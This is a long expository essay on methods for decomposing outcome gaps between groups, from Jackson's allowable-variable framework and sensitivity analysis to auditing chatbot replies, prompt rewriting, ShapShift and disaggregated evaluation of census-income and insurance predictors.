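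| How the analyst treats insurance | Measured gap | Reduction from equalising treatment | Residual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome-allowable and target-allowable | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Target-allowable only | 14 | 0 | 14 |
| Non-allowable, but used to control confounding | 14 | 4 | 10 |
| Left out altogether | 14 | 5.4 | 8.6 |

The first three rows are correct answers to different questions. In the first, the analyst accepts any difference that comes from insurance, so there is no gap to explain. In the second, the analyst counts that difference as part of the gap but still allows doctors to treat insured patients more often. Equalising treatment among people with the same insurance then leaves the gap unchanged. In the third, group 1 receives treatment at group 0's overall rate of 50%. The last row is wrong because it attributes some of the benefit of being insured to treatment.

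Jackson shows that these choices are implicit in standard methods. Estimators of natural direct and indirect effects treat every variable as in the first row. A version of the Oaxaca-Blinder method that reweights people follows the second row, and the usual linear version follows the third. The linear version therefore handles insurance well, but it also would have doctors ignore a patient's blood pressure and diabetes. *The Importance of Equity Value Judgments and Estimator-Estimand Alignment in Measuring Disparity* (Chang, Nguyen and Jackson, 2023) discusses the need to match the estimator to the value judgement.

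Diabetes shows why the gap and the intervention need separate lists of adjustment variables. Barriers to care make chronic illness more common among Black patients, and a good health system can manage it. Jackson therefore doesn't adjust the gap for chronic illness, though he still expects doctors to consider it when they prescribe. If a regulator were using the gap to grade clinics, he would adjust for existing illness, because otherwise clinics with sicker patients would score worse and might start avoiding those patients.

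People can dispute these judgements, and Jackson's criteria, such as whether society can modify a variable or respond to its effects, sometimes conflict. His framework at least lets readers see where analysts disagree. Two analysts who report residuals of 14 and 10 may agree on every fact and differ only on whether insurance should influence treatment.

Controlling for non-allowable variables can have a large effect in real data. Park and colleagues studied the gap in heart health between Black women and white men, with education as the mediator and age and genetic vulnerability as the allowable variables. Equalising education appeared to remove 50.2% of the gap. When they also controlled for childhood poverty and abuse, the figure fell to 37.3%. The measured gap stayed the same because they used the childhood variables only to estimate the effect of education. The confidence intervals for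 the two reductions overlap considerably, so the size of the change is uncertain.

### What a random draw hides

Random draws can lower a group's average outcome just by changing which members have the mediator. Suppose half of each group has a degree. In group 1, the members with degrees each gain 10 from them, and the rest would gain nothing from a degree. Random draws keep the share of graduates at a half but give half the degrees to people who gain nothing from them, so group 1's average falls by 2.5 and the gap widens.

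The finer split that Yu and Elwert propose keeps this loss separate. It has four components, in which $D$ marks who has the treatment, such as a degree, $\tau$ is the gain from it and $Y^0$ is a person's outcome without it:

$$\bar Y_0-\bar Y_1=\underbrace{E_0(Y^0)-E_1(Y^0)}_{\text{baseline}}+\underbrace{E_1(\tau)[E_0(D)-E_1(D)]}_{\text{prevalence}}+\underbrace{E_0(D)[E_0(\tau)-E_1(\tau)]}_{\text{effect}}+\underbrace{\mathrm{Cov}_0(D,\tau)-\mathrm{Cov}_1(D,\tau)}_{\text{selection}}$$

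The selection component is positive when group 0 is better than group 1 at getting the treatment to the people who gain most. Randomly reshuffling the treatment within each group removes this component. Then giving group 1 treatment values drawn from group 0 removes the prevalence component. Finally, taking the treatment away from everyone removes the effect component, leaving only the baseline.

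We can apply the formula to the table of high and low scores by treating a high score as the treatment and assuming that everyone within a group gains the same amount from it. The formula then gives −2 for baseline, 0 for prevalence, 8 for effect and 0 for selection. This is much more informative than a residual of 6, because it shows that group 1 would be slightly ahead if nobody had a high score, and that it is behind because its members gain nothing from high scores.

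But the finer split also depends on an arbitrary choice of which score counts as the treatment. If the analyst treats a low score as the treatment, the baseline becomes 8 and the effect component becomes −2. Yu and Elwert acknowledge this in a footnote, adding that the prevalence and selection components do not change. The baseline is therefore meaningful only if a situation in which nobody has the treatment is worth considering.

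Yu and Elwert's version is clearly better for explaining why a gap exists. The random draw is more useful for forecasting a programme that would hand out places by lottery or by a fixed rule, because any loss of good matching is then an effect of the programme. Target-allowable variables also preserve some of the matching. If patients with the highest blood pressure gain most from treatment, drawing treatment decisions at random within each blood pressure level keeps treatment going to them. Yu and Elwert's split also has a conditional version that works within such levels and still reports any remaining selection separately.

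The random draw also applies to more kinds of mediator. Yu and Elwert's formula works only for a treatment that people either have or lack, which rules out a test score measured in points. *Estimation Strategies for Causal Decomposition Analysis with Allowability Specifications* (Jackson, Chang and colleagues, 2026) provides estimators for continuous mediators and for several mediators at once. Some of these don't require a model of the mediator's distribution, which is hard to model when the mediator is continuous.

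Neither approach forecasts the effect of an ordinary expansion of college places. The new students would be those who had narrowly missed out before, and their gains may differ from the average gain that both formulas use.

### How strong an omitted common cause would have to be

Shen and colleagues use a sensitivity analysis to measure how fragile the estimated benefit of parental support is. Suicidal thoughts affected 45.1% of the sexual minority adolescents and 20.0% of the heterosexual ones. Equalising parental support among adolescents of the same age and sex would lower the rate for sexual minority adolescents to an estimated 41.1%. This is a reduction of 4 percentage points (95% confidence interval 0.6 to 6.9), which leaves a residual of 21.1 points.

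The estimate of 41.1% is a weighted average, in which adolescents with supportive parents count for more because such parents are less common in the sexual minority group. If the analysis omits a common cause, the weights are wrong. Shen and colleagues suppose that each correct weight $w^*$ differs from the estimated weight $w$ by at most a factor $\Lambda$:

$$\frac{1}{\Lambda}\le\frac{w^*}{w}\le\Lambda$$

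They then look for the errors within this limit that would weaken the result most. In the worst case for a yes-or-no outcome, every adolescent with suicidal thoughts should have counted $\Lambda$ times as much, and every other adolescent $1/\Lambda$ times as much. This multiplies the odds of suicidal thoughts by $\Lambda^2$. A rate of 41.1% corresponds to odds of 0.70, and the original 45.1% to odds of 0.82. The reduction therefore disappears when $\Lambda^2$ reaches about 1.18, which requires a $\Lambda$ of only about 1.09.

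An error of 9% in the weights could therefore reduce the estimated benefit of parental support to zero, and an error of 2% is enough for the confidence interval to include zero. The residual is much less sensitive to such errors, since $\Lambda$ would have to be 1.68 to bring it to zero. These are worst cases, because they assume that the errors are related to the outcome in the most unfavourable way possible.

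To judge whether such errors are likely, Shen and colleagues compare a possible omitted cause with the variables they measured. For example, a hereditary tendency to poor mental health could make parents less supportive and their children more prone to suicidal thoughts. If this tendency differed between supported and unsupported adolescents as much as family conflict does, and each standard deviation of it raised the probability of suicidal thoughts by about 7.5 percentage points, it would cancel the reduction in the gap. That seems plausible enough to leave the benefit of parental support in doubt. The bias would have to be six times as large to hide a complete closure of the gap, which they consider unlikely.

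The calculation covers omitted common causes but not reverse causation, which could occur if adolescents with suicidal thoughts come to see their parents as less supportive. Shen and colleagues repeated the analysis without the adolescents who had such thoughts when the study began and found similar results.

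## When the outcome is a model's output

Suppose that two groups of users, A and B, send requests to the same chatbot, and that the outcome is a quality score for each reply. Write $X$ for everything the system receives: the user's message, earlier messages in the conversation, the developer's hidden instructions and any information about the account. The model is a function $f$, and the score of its reply is $f(X)$. A chatbot chooses its words partly at random, so $f(x)$ means the average score over many replies to the same input $x$. If $p_A(x)$ and $p_B(x)$ are the shares of each group's requests that consist of input $x$, the group gap is

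$$\sum_x f(x)\,p_A(x)-\sum_x f(x)\,p_B(x)$$

The same $f$ appears in both sums because a model that receives the same input from two people produces the same reply, apart from random variation. With wages there were two functions, $f_0$ and $f_1$, because Black and white men with the same test score and childhood circumstances could still earn different amounts.

This makes the analysis easier in two ways. First, an analyst with access to a chatbot can send it a request and score the reply, whereas Jackson and VanderWeele needed a regression to estimate what Black men from poor homes would earn with high test scores. Second, overlap matters less, because the analyst can send a request that combines a topic and a style that nobody in group B has combined.

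Unmeasured common causes are also less of a threat here than they are for wages, which depend on neighbourhoods, contacts and much else that a survey omits. A reply depends only on $X$ and chance, so if the provider has logged all of $X$, nothing outside the log can affect the output systematically. However, analysts rarely use all of $X$. They reduce each prompt to a few labels, such as topic and formality, and whatever the labels miss can still distort the estimates.

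### Why equalising every input leaves no residual

If we treat the whole of $X$ as the mediator and give each member of group B an input drawn at random from group A's, group B's average becomes $\sum_x f(x)\,p_A(x)$, which is group A's average. The residual disparity is then zero, and the disparity reduction is the entire gap. This holds for every $f$, so we learn nothing about the model from it.

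Suppose the quality of a model's reply depends only on the name at the bottom of the request. Replies are worth 80 points if the name is typical of group A and 60 if it is typical of group B. If everyone signs with a name typical of their group, the gap is 20 points. Equalising all inputs gives group B the names of group A, and the gap disappears. The provider could truthfully say that input features explain 100% of the gap, although the model discriminates by design. The same would be true of a model that receives group membership as a separate input, provided the analyst counts membership as part of $X$.

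Dutta, Venkatesh and Grover (2022) proved a version of this result in *Quantifying Feature Contributions to Overall Disparity Using Information Theory*. They measure disparity as the number of bits of information a decision gives about group membership. If the input features fully determine the decision, the features' contributions add up to the whole disparity, leaving no unexplained part. They had in mind cases like university admissions, where staff may see an applicant's gender and adjust an algorithm's recommendation. An unexplained part can reveal that kind of adjustment, because the adjustment uses information outside the recorded inputs, but it cannot reveal a model's response to a group signal within those inputs.

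ChatGPT has a feature that openly works this way. According to OpenAI's *Age prediction in ChatGPT*, the system estimates whether an account belongs to someone under 18 from signals such as the general topics discussed, the times of day the account is active and how long it has existed. OpenAI's *Our approach to age prediction* adds the user's stated age to the list. Accounts classed as probably under 18 receive extra safeguards, for example against graphic violence. Teenagers and adults therefore get different replies on purpose, and for good reasons. Yet equalising all these signals would leave no residual gap. An outside researcher with only the text of the prompts would probably find one, because account age and hours of use also affect the replies.

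A residual can therefore appear only when the analyst equalises some input features and leaves out others. It measures what the omitted features contribute. It is not evidence that the model treats the groups differently when their inputs are the same, so the common reading of an unexplained wage gap as discrimination does not apply here.

The zero-residual result applies to a model's outputs but not to its errors, because an error also depends on the truth, which can differ between groups at the same input. Wang, Ustun and Calmon (2019), in *Repairing without Retraining*, give an example with two yes-or-no inputs and a classifier that predicts "yes" whenever the second input is 1. The false positive rate, the share of true "no" cases that the classifier labels "yes", is about 46% in the worse-served group and 21% in the other. Giving the worse-served group the other group's inputs raises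 its rate to about 65%, widening the gap from 25 to 44 percentage points. For the same reason, *Understanding challenges to the interpretation of disaggregated evaluations of algorithmic fairness* (2025) finds that inputs explain differences in a group-blind model's performance only if the groups differ in their inputs and not in how inputs relate to the truth.

### Dividing a gap between topic and wording

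Equalising chosen features is still informative. In this invented example, the quality of a chatbot's replies depends on two features of the prompt.

| Average quality | Formal wording | Informal wording |
|---|---|---|
| Technical topic | 90 | 80 |
| Everyday topic | 70 | 50 |

Technical questions make up 60% of group A's prompts and 40% of group B's. Within each topic, group A words 75% of its prompts formally and group B 25%. The average outcome is 78.5 for group A and 66 for group B, a gap of 12.5.

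An analyst who has labelled only the topics finds that group B receives worse replies than group A on the same topic, averaging 82.5 against 87.5 for technical questions and 55 against 65 for everyday ones. Giving group B the same mix of topics as group A raises its average to 0.6 × 82.5 + 0.4 × 55 = 71.5. The disparity reduction is 5.5 and the residual is 7. All of the residual comes from wording, but the analyst has not labelled wording and could mistake the residual for unequal treatment.

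With both features labelled, the analyst can equalise them one after the other. The result depends on the order.

| | Credited to topic | Credited to wording |
|---|---|---|
| Topic first, then wording | 5.5 | 7 |
| Wording first, then topic | 4.5 | 8 |
| Average of the two orders | 5 | 7.5 |

Formal wording adds 20 points to an everyday prompt but only 10 to a technical one. Changing the topics first leaves group B with fewer everyday prompts, so formal wording then adds less. The two orders would give the same results if formal wording added the same number of points to both kinds of prompt.

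This is the choice of reference group in another form. If group A received group B's topics instead, its average would fall by 4.5, from 78.5 to 74, which is the same amount attributed to topic when it comes second. Reversals like those Quintero and colleagues found in hospital data can therefore occur with a group-blind model too, for example if technical topics improved replies to formal prompts and worsened replies to informal ones.

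In their work on functional ANOVA, Quintero and colleagues note that there is generally no reason to prefer one order, and that analysts may want to average over all of them. A feature's average contribution is called its Shapley value, after the economist Lloyd Shapley, who in 1953 proposed a formula for dividing a reward among players who earned it together. Shapley values always add up to the whole gap, here 5 + 7.5 = 12.5. But the number of combinations to evaluate doubles with each additional feature, so 20 features require about a million.

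Shapley values are a convention for dividing a total and do not predict the effect of a change. Equalising only topic would reduce the gap by 5.5, and equalising only wording would reduce it by 8. A provider choosing between a project to change what group B asks about and a project to change how group B writes needs those two figures, even though they add up to more than the gap.

### When wording is the group signal

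The numbers would be the same if the chatbot used informal wording to infer group membership. Suppose one chatbot gives poor replies to informal prompts because they tend to leave out details it needs. Another gives equally poor replies because it learned in training to associate informal wording with group B and to give that group simpler answers. Both can produce the same four averages, and so the same Shapley value of 7.5 for wording. But for the second chatbot, those 7.5 points are different treatment based on inferred group membership, which would also harm members of group A who write informally.

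It is therefore hard to decide whether wording is allowable in Jackson's sense. Someone who thinks it fair for replies to vary with wording would be concerned only with the 4.5 points that remain after equalising it, while someone who objects would count all 12.5 points. Their judgement should presumably depend on why the model responds to wording, which cannot be determined from the averages.

Testing the model with an explicit signal, such as a name, does not settle the question either. In *It's How You Ask*, Van Koevering and Field (2026) found that wording more common among women changed the replies of four models, while names had no effect. A model can ignore names and still respond to wording as a mark of gender. A more promising way to separate the two explanations is to change a prompt's wording, keep its details the same, and send it to the model again.

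### Reweighting logged prompts or rewriting them

An analyst can equalise wording by reweighting or rewriting group B's prompts. Reweighting needs no access to the model. It leaves the logged prompts and scores unchanged, but gives each formal prompt a weight of 3 (75% divided by 25%) and each informal one a weight of 1/3 (25% divided by 75%). For rewriting, the analyst makes two-thirds of the informal prompts formal, sends them to the model and scores the new replies.

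The two methods give the same result only if formal and informal prompts do not differ in any other way that affects the outcome. Suppose that people who write formally also give more detail, and that the detail accounts for 60% of the apparent benefit of formal wording. Reweighting still raises group B's average by 8 points, because the formal prompts that count three times are also more detailed. Rewriting the prompts to change only their wording raises it by 3.2 points.

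The 8 points are a forecast of what would happen if all of group B learned to write the way its more formal members do. The 3.2 points are a forecast of what would happen if software corrected the style of each prompt before the model received it. Rewriting is the better way to find out what the model responds to, because reweighting mixes the effect of wording with the effects of whatever usually accompanies it.

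Reweighting could in principle adjust for detail too, along with length, spelling and language. But each added feature leaves fewer prompts in group B that resemble those in group A, and almost no two complete prompts are identical. If the features nearly determine the group, which is known as subgroup separability, group B has very few comparable prompts to reweight.

### What an imperfect rewrite changes

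Analysts usually have a language model do the rewriting, and it tends to change more than they asked for. *Mind the Gap* (Zhang and Yu, 2025) shows a customer's request for help with a trip to Paris, rewritten in a more polished style. The polished version changes the trip to a vacation and asks for the best deals instead of good options. The terse version keeps only the destination, the month, and the mention of flights and hotels.

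Zhang and Yu tested whether automatic style correction would help a model recognise what customers wanted. They had trained the model on messages to human staff, and customers wrote less politely and less grammatically to a chatbot. Rewriting the chatbot messages in the style of the training data should have made them easier for the model, but it reduced accuracy by 1.9%. Zhang and Yu suggest that the rewriting obscured cues to the customer's intention or introduced unnatural phrasing.

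*RATE* (Reber, Richardson and colleagues, 2024) proposes correcting for such side effects by rewriting each text twice. The paper studies reward models, which score replies and help to train chatbots. In one example, a film review full of typos begins with a vowel and scores −7.6. A language model rewrites it to begin with a consonant and, without being asked, corrects the typos. The score rises to −5.6. Comparing the original with this rewrite would suggest that starting with a vowel lowers the score by 2 points. The language model then rewrites the new version to begin with a vowel again. The typos stay corrected and the score stays at −5.6, so comparing the two rewrites correctly gives an estimated effect of zero.

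In reviews that began with a vowel, they added typos to a growing share of the words. The estimate from a single rewrite became increasingly wrong, while the estimate from two rewrites stayed close to zero. Rewriting 25,000 reviews twice cost only about $60.

The proof that rewriting twice works requires two assumptions. Side effects must be the same in both directions of the rewrite, and their effect on the score must add to the effect of the feature under study. Both assumptions are doubtful for formality. A language model may add details when it makes a prompt more formal and drop them when it makes a prompt less formal, as in the Paris example. Extra detail may also affect the score more for some topics than for others. Rewriting twice should therefore remove side effects that occur in both directions, such as corrected typos, but not a systematic difference in content between formal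 and informal versions.

Researchers also check whether rewrites preserve meaning, with mixed results:

- *Style over Substance?* (2026) rewrites scientific papers to resemble the English of native or non-native speakers. An automatic measure of agreement in content, with a maximum of 1, ranges from 0.895 to 0.982.
- In *How Robust Is Multimodal Claim Verification to LLM Rewriting?* (2026), four researchers judged 282 rewritten scientific claims and found 81.8% consistent with the originals. They often disagreed about which ones had changed, with an agreement score of only 0.25 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.
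- Van Koevering and Field had people compare 60 rewritten prompts with the originals. A majority judged that 57 of them still asked for the same task.

A rewritten prompt should preserve the task and still sound like something a person would write. On a five-point scale of realism, Van Koevering and Field's raters gave real prompts an average of 4.37 and rewritten ones 3.84. If the versions with wording typical of women sound odder than the others, some of the difference in the models' replies could come from that oddness rather than from wording that women actually use. In one of their pairs, the direct version asks for an email to schedule a mid-year review, while the other suggests composing the email together. The second is close to a different request, so a more conversational reply to it is reasonable.

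### Conversations with several turns

The method is harder to apply when a conversation continues. A user's second message depends on the first reply, so $X$ at the second turn partly depends on the model's own output. If a chatbot gives group B worse first replies, its members will send more complaints and corrections. An analyst who equalises the second messages would attribute the gap to what users wrote, although the chatbot's earlier replies caused it. Reviewers' scores posed the same problem in the study of research funding.

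Rewriting the first message also leads the model to give a new reply, and the logged second message may no longer make sense as a response to it. The analyst then has to simulate the user or stop after one turn. Zhang and Yu's training data contains only the first message of each conversation, to exclude the influence of later clarifications and guidance from staff. Using only the first message is the safest choice for splitting a gap, but it misses any gap that develops later in the conversation.

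### From counterfactual inputs to ShapShift

Computer scientists have been adapting these methods to models since at least 2019, mostly for models that make predictions from tables of data. Wang and colleagues wanted to repair a classifier that they could query but not retrain, so they looked for a distribution of inputs for the worse-served group that would make the gap as small as possible. Their algorithm calculates how the gap would change if each input became slightly more common, shifts the distribution to reduce the gap, and repeats. In the example where copying the other group's inputs widened the gap in false positives, a different distribution removed it completely.

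The result shows how to close a gap but doesn't explain why the gap exists. When the gap is in the outputs, the first step makes inputs with high outputs more common, whether or not the groups already differed in those inputs. Wang and colleagues also prove that if a gap remains under even the best input distribution, the relationship between the inputs and the truth must differ between the groups.

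Dutta and colleagues showed that "contribution" can mean two things when features are correlated. Suppose two course scores are always identical and carry information about gender, but an admissions rule uses only the first. An interventional measure, which changes one score at a time and observes the decision, assigns the whole disparity of half a bit to the first score. A distributional measure uses only the recorded data, in which the two scores are indistinguishable, so it assigns a quarter of a bit to each.

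The interventional measure describes the present rule correctly. But a university that relied on it might drop the first score, retrain its model on the second, and find the disparity unchanged. An analyst who can query a chatbot should use interventions to learn what it responds to now, and treat the distributional measure as a warning about which features could reproduce the disparity after a repair. This matters for text because topic, spelling, greetings and names may all carry the same information about a user's group.

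In another of their examples, the first score is the sum of a person's ability and a gender term, and the second is ability alone. The second score carries no information about gender by itself, but subtracting it from the first recovers gender exactly. Both measures assign the second score a quarter of a bit, whereas checking features one at a time for group signals would miss it.

An average gap can also hide discrimination altogether. Dutta and colleagues describe a rule that admits high-scoring applicants from one group and low-scoring applicants from the other. If half of each group scores highly, both groups have the same admission rate, so there is no gap to split. Yet when measured by interventions, group membership contributes half a bit and the score contributes minus half a bit.

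In *A hierarchical decomposition for explaining ML performance discrepancies*, Feng, Singh and colleagues (2024) ask why a model that predicts hospital readmissions performs worse for heart failure patients than for patients in general. They compare this to explaining income and health gaps, for which economists use the Oaxaca-Blinder method. They replace one part of the data at a time to see how much of the gap it accounts for, starting with the patients' demographics, then the diagnoses given demographics, and finally the relationship between all of these and readmission. They then use Shapley values to divide the second and third contributions among individual variables. If the gap were in the model's outputs instead of its errors, the third contribution would be zero.

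Feng and colleagues found it difficult to define a change in just one variable. If topic influences wording, for example, giving group B the topics of group A could mean keeping each person's present wording or letting it change with the topic. Without a causal diagram, the data are not enough to choose between these, so they assume that the variables they change come first and the others follow. They score each variable by how well its assumed change reproduces the differences in performance across types of patient. The score is a share of variation, so it does not measure how many points of the gap a variable accounts for.

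Their follow-up method uses hypothesis tests, which need less data. In *Who experiences large model decay and why?*, Singh, Xia and colleagues (2025) first test whether performance has fallen by more than a chosen amount in any sufficiently large subgroup. If it has, they test whether a change in a few variables adequately explains the drop. A variable counts as a possible explanation when the test fails to reject it, so many candidates can remain when the dataset is small. Singh and colleagues leave it to an expert to identify the true cause.

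*Model Monitoring in the Absence of Labeled Data via Feature Attributions Distributions* (Mougan Navarro, 2025) takes a different approach, comparing explanations across groups. It calculates how much each feature contributed to each prediction, then tests whether a classifier can predict a person's group from those contributions. If it can, the model fails the test of equal treatment. The chatbot in the example above would fail just because group A asks more technical questions, so this test can't distinguish different inputs from different treatment either.

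The method closest to the worked example is that of Bewley, Amoukou and colleagues (2026), in *ShapShift*. It explains why a fixed model's average prediction differs between two sets of data, and it does so with a decision tree, which sorts cases by a series of yes-or-no questions. For the chatbot, the tree might ask whether the topic is technical and then, within each topic, whether the wording is formal. The two groups differ in three proportions, and averaging over all orders divides the gap of 12.5 among them:

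| Difference between the groups | Contribution |
|---|---|
| Share of technical prompts | 5 |
| Share of formal wording among technical prompts | 2.5 |
| Share of formal wording among everyday prompts | 5 |

This is more useful than a single figure of 7.5 for wording, because it shows that two-thirds of wording's contribution arises in everyday prompts.

A small tree cannot capture everything about a complex model, so Bewley and colleagues report the remainder as an unexplained term. In 250 comparisons between US states and years, using census data, trees with eight end points left on average less than 6% of the difference unexplained for every type of model. But the figure depends heavily on how the tree is built. For a neural network that predicts diabetes, a standard tree with ten end points left 73% of the difference unexplained, while one built specifically to reduce the unexplained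 term left 8.1%.

Since the model is the same function in both datasets, that term can only reflect input features that the tree does not capture. A low figure is not evidence of fairness, because if a model responded mainly to a group signal, a tree that split on that signal would explain nearly everything.

Bewley and colleagues also compare their method, ShapShift, with two that move data points instead of reweighting them. They check each explanation against what happens to the model's average prediction when the data change. The median correlation is 0.998 for ShapShift, and 0.875 and 0.755 for the alternatives. But they test ShapShift by reweighting and the alternatives by moving points, so the comparison does not show that reweighting is the better intervention.

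ShapShift has so far been tested on tables, where the columns supply the features. Bewley and colleagues suggest that it could be extended to other data if the analyst first had a set of interpretable features. For chatbot prompts, someone would have to choose and label those features. If a label such as "informal" contained information about the user's group, that information would become part of the explanation.

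## Census-data predictors: reweighting one group to resemble another

Census tables avoid the labelling problem because they already have columns for age, schooling, hours worked and so on. They also contain the true answer, so if a model predicts whether someone earns more than $50,000, an analyst can check the prediction against that person's recorded income. The analyst can therefore compare the model's performance across groups, as well as its predictions. In *Designing Disaggregated Evaluations of AI Systems*, Barocas, Krones and colleagues (2021) use the term "disaggregated evaluation" for assessing and reporting a system's performance separately for different groups of people.

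Stephen Pfohl and colleagues argue in *Understanding challenges to the interpretation of disaggregated evaluations of algorithmic fairness* that gaps in performance between groups are normal even when the data are representative and the model is as accurate as the data allow, though auditors often treat such gaps as evidence of unfairness. In their data on Californian workers, about 50% of White workers and 20% of Hispanic workers earn more than $50,000. A model that predicted $50,000 or less for everyone would be right for about 80% of the Hispanic workers and 50% of the White workers, a gap that comes entirely from the difference in incomes.

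### Controlled evaluation step by step

Pfohl and colleagues propose a controlled evaluation, which tests whether a particular difference between the groups explains the gap. The analyst first chooses a control variable $V$. It can be the inputs $X$, the true outcome $Y$, or the model's score $R$, which is the probability it assigns to a "yes". For a group $g$, the analyst then does the following:

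1. Calculate the performance metric for group $g$, as in a disaggregated evaluation.
2. Train a second model to estimate $P(g\mid V)$, the probability that someone with a given value of $V$ belongs to group $g$.
3. Weight everyone in the population, including the members of group $g$, by that probability. The weighted population now has group $g$'s distribution of $V$.
4. Recalculate the metric in the weighted population and subtract the result from group $g$'s own metric. The difference is the statistic $T_g$.

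Suppose that groups A and B have 100 members each, and that the only input is whether a person has a degree. In group A, 80 people have one, compared with 20 in group B. The model is right for 90% of graduates and 70% of non-graduates in both groups, so its accuracy is 74% for group B and 80% for the whole population. Each person's weight is the probability that someone with their education belongs to group B, which is 0.2 for graduates and 0.8 for non-graduates. After weighting, one-fifth of the population are graduates, as in group B, and the model's accuracy is 74%, also as in group B. $T_B$ is therefore zero, which means education explains the gap.

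Now suppose that the model is right 10 percentage points less often for group B at both levels of education. Its accuracy for group B falls to 64%. The weighted population's accuracy is 67.2%, so $T_B$ is −3.2 points. Education no longer explains everything, but $T_B$ is much smaller than the 10-point difference between people with the same education. Members of group B make up 68% of the weighted population, so the calculation mostly compares the group with itself. In general,

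$$T_g=\sum_v p_g(v)\,[1-P(g\mid v)]\,d(v)$$

where $d(v)$ is the difference in performance between group $g$ and everyone else with the same $v$. Pfohl and colleagues use $T_g$ to test whether any such difference exists, which is a reasonable use. Its size is not the residual disparity of the earlier sections, and reading it that way would make most gaps look better explained than they are.

### Four ways for groups to differ

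Whether $T_g$ is zero depends on how the groups differ. Under covariate shift, the groups have different inputs, but people with the same inputs have the same chance of each outcome. For example, one group might work shorter hours, while the same hours bring the same income in both groups. Under outcome shift, the groups have the same inputs but different outcomes. For example, two groups might match in age and schooling, but one lives in a low-wage region and the data don't record region.

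In medicine the outcome often causes the inputs, because a disease produces symptoms. Label shift means that the disease is more common in one group but looks the same in both. Presentation shift means that the disease is equally common in both groups but looks different in each. *A Primer on Causal and Statistical Dataset Biases* (Jones and Glocker, 2025) gives the example of clinics that refer patients for ultrasound at different stages of an illness, so that scans of the same disease differ between clinics. Real groups often differ in several of these ways at once.

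An outcome shift can disappear when the analyst adds a column. In *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift*, Cai, Namkoong and Yadlowsky (2023) trained a model on census data from West Virginia to predict whether people had a job, deliberately leaving out education. Its accuracy was 70% in West Virginia and 61% in Maryland, where people tend to be better educated. They attributed much of the drop to a changed relationship between inputs and employment. With education included, accuracy in Maryland rose to 70%. *LLM Embeddings Improve Test-time Adaptation to Tabular Y|X-Shifts* (2024) attributes the prevalence of such changes in tabular data to missing columns, which are common there, and hidden common causes.

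The recorded outcomes can also be wrong. In another of Jones and Glocker's examples, a language model extracts diagnoses from radiology reports and does so less accurately in some languages. Patients with identical scans then have different recorded diagnoses, which looks like an outcome shift although the disease is the same.

The next table gives the control variables that explain a performance gap, for the best possible model of each kind.

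| Difference between the groups | Group-blind model | Model that receives group membership |
|---|---|---|
| Covariate shift | Inputs, or the model's scores | Inputs, or the model's scores |
| Label shift | True outcome | The model's scores |
| Outcome shift, presentation shift or a mixture | None of the three | The model's scores |

With label shift, sick patients in both groups have the same distribution of symptoms, so a group-blind model gives them the same distribution of scores and has the same error rate for both. A model that receives group membership also uses the higher rate of disease in one group, so it gives different scores to patients from different groups with identical symptoms. Controlling for the true outcome then no longer removes the gap between groups.

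The scores explain the gap in the right-hand column because the best possible model for each group is calibrated. In every group, 30% of people with a score of 0.3 turn out to be a "yes". Performance can then differ between groups only because a larger share of one group has scores near 0.5, where the outcome is hardest to predict.

Most models perform worse than the best possible one. If such a model isn't given group membership, the inputs still explain the gap under covariate shift, and the true outcome still explains it under label shift. If it is given group membership, none of the three is guaranteed to explain any of the gap.

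### Gaps in performance and gaps in output

The table applies only to performance. For a gap in outputs, such as the share of each group that the model predicts will earn more than $50,000, controlling for all of a group-blind model's inputs gives a $T_g$ of zero under every kind of shift, just as equalising the whole prompt left no residual for the chatbot. Pfohl and colleagues report the same pattern for the share of positive predictions as for their other metrics. With a group-blind model and that control, a result other than zero could come only from estimation error.

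A performance gap that the inputs do not explain therefore shows that the same inputs go with different outcomes in the two groups, and that a group-blind model will perform worse for at least one of them than a model given group membership. An output gap cannot show this, but measuring a performance gap requires a true outcome for each person, which a chatbot's provider seldom has.

### Simulations and the American Community Survey

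Pfohl and colleagues first tested these predictions on simulated data with two groups and a single input. For each type of shift, they trained models on 50,000 simulated people and tested them on another 20,000. The results generally matched the theory. Except under covariate shift, giving the model group membership usually improved its predictions, and controlling for the input did not explain a group-blind model's performance gap between the groups.

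They then used Californian records from the American Community Survey, a large annual survey by the US Census Bureau. The income task covers working adults. The insurance task is to predict who has public health insurance among people aged 65 or younger with incomes below $30,000. The group-blind models do not use race as an input.

| Group | People in the income task | Earn over $50,000 | People in the insurance task | Have public insurance |
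|---|---|---|---|---|
| White | 412,572 | 50.4% | 236,842 | 29.9% |
| Hispanic | 313,007 | 20.0% | 317,534 | 39.3% |
| Asian | 151,163 | 44.9% | 104,642 | 28.6% |
| Black | 40,764 | 32.7% | 41,090 | 50.7% |
| Multiracial | 23,781 | 37.4% | 20,734 | 32.3% |
| Other | 8,910 | 30.4% | 8,590 | 39.7% |

For income, differences in inputs such as occupation, education and working hours explained more of the performance gaps than they did for insurance, and adding race and ethnicity to the model improved it only slightly. For insurance, controlling for the inputs generally did not explain the gaps, and adding a person's group to the model improved predictions for nearly every group. People with the same recorded circumstances evidently have different chances of being publicly insured depending on their group. The survey data cannot show why, and Pfohl and colleagues do not claim to know the causal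 structure.

The smallest group, "Other", which combines American Indians, Alaska Natives, Native Hawaiians and Pacific Islanders, was an exception in the income task. The group-blind model's scores were miscalibrated for this group. Adding group membership as an input did not correct this, but training a separate model for each group did. Pfohl and colleagues suggest that the shared model may have fitted the group poorly because the data included so few of its members.

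### When the inputs give the group away

Inputs can also appear to explain a gap when they do not. This happens under subgroup separability, a term that comes from medical imaging, where Jones, Roschewitz and Glocker (2023), in *The Role of Subgroup Separability in Group-Fair Medical Image Classification*, used it for the ease with which a model can identify a person's group. Pfohl and colleagues show what happens when the inputs almost determine the group. A well-fitted group-blind model predicts

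$$E[Y\mid X]=\sum_g E[Y\mid X,g]\,P(g\mid X)$$

The model's prediction is an average of the right predictions for each group, weighted by how likely each group is given the inputs. Suppose people with certain inputs have a 60% chance of a high income if they belong to group A and 40% if they belong to group B. If such people are equally likely to come from either group, the model predicts 50%, which is wrong for both. If 99% of them come from group A, the model predicts 0.99 × 60% + 0.01 × 40% = 59.8%, which is almost right for group A.

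The group-blind model behaves as if it had been given group membership. Almost nobody in group B has these inputs, so the data contain hardly any evidence that the outcome would be different for people in group B who did. The whole gap therefore looks like covariate shift, whatever its real cause.

In one of the simulations, for example, the groups have opposite outcome rules: a higher input makes a "yes" more likely in one group and less likely in the other. When the groups' average inputs were two standard deviations apart, controlling for the input did not explain the performance gap. When Pfohl and colleagues moved the averages to four standard deviations apart and left the outcome rules unchanged, the input seemed to explain the gap.

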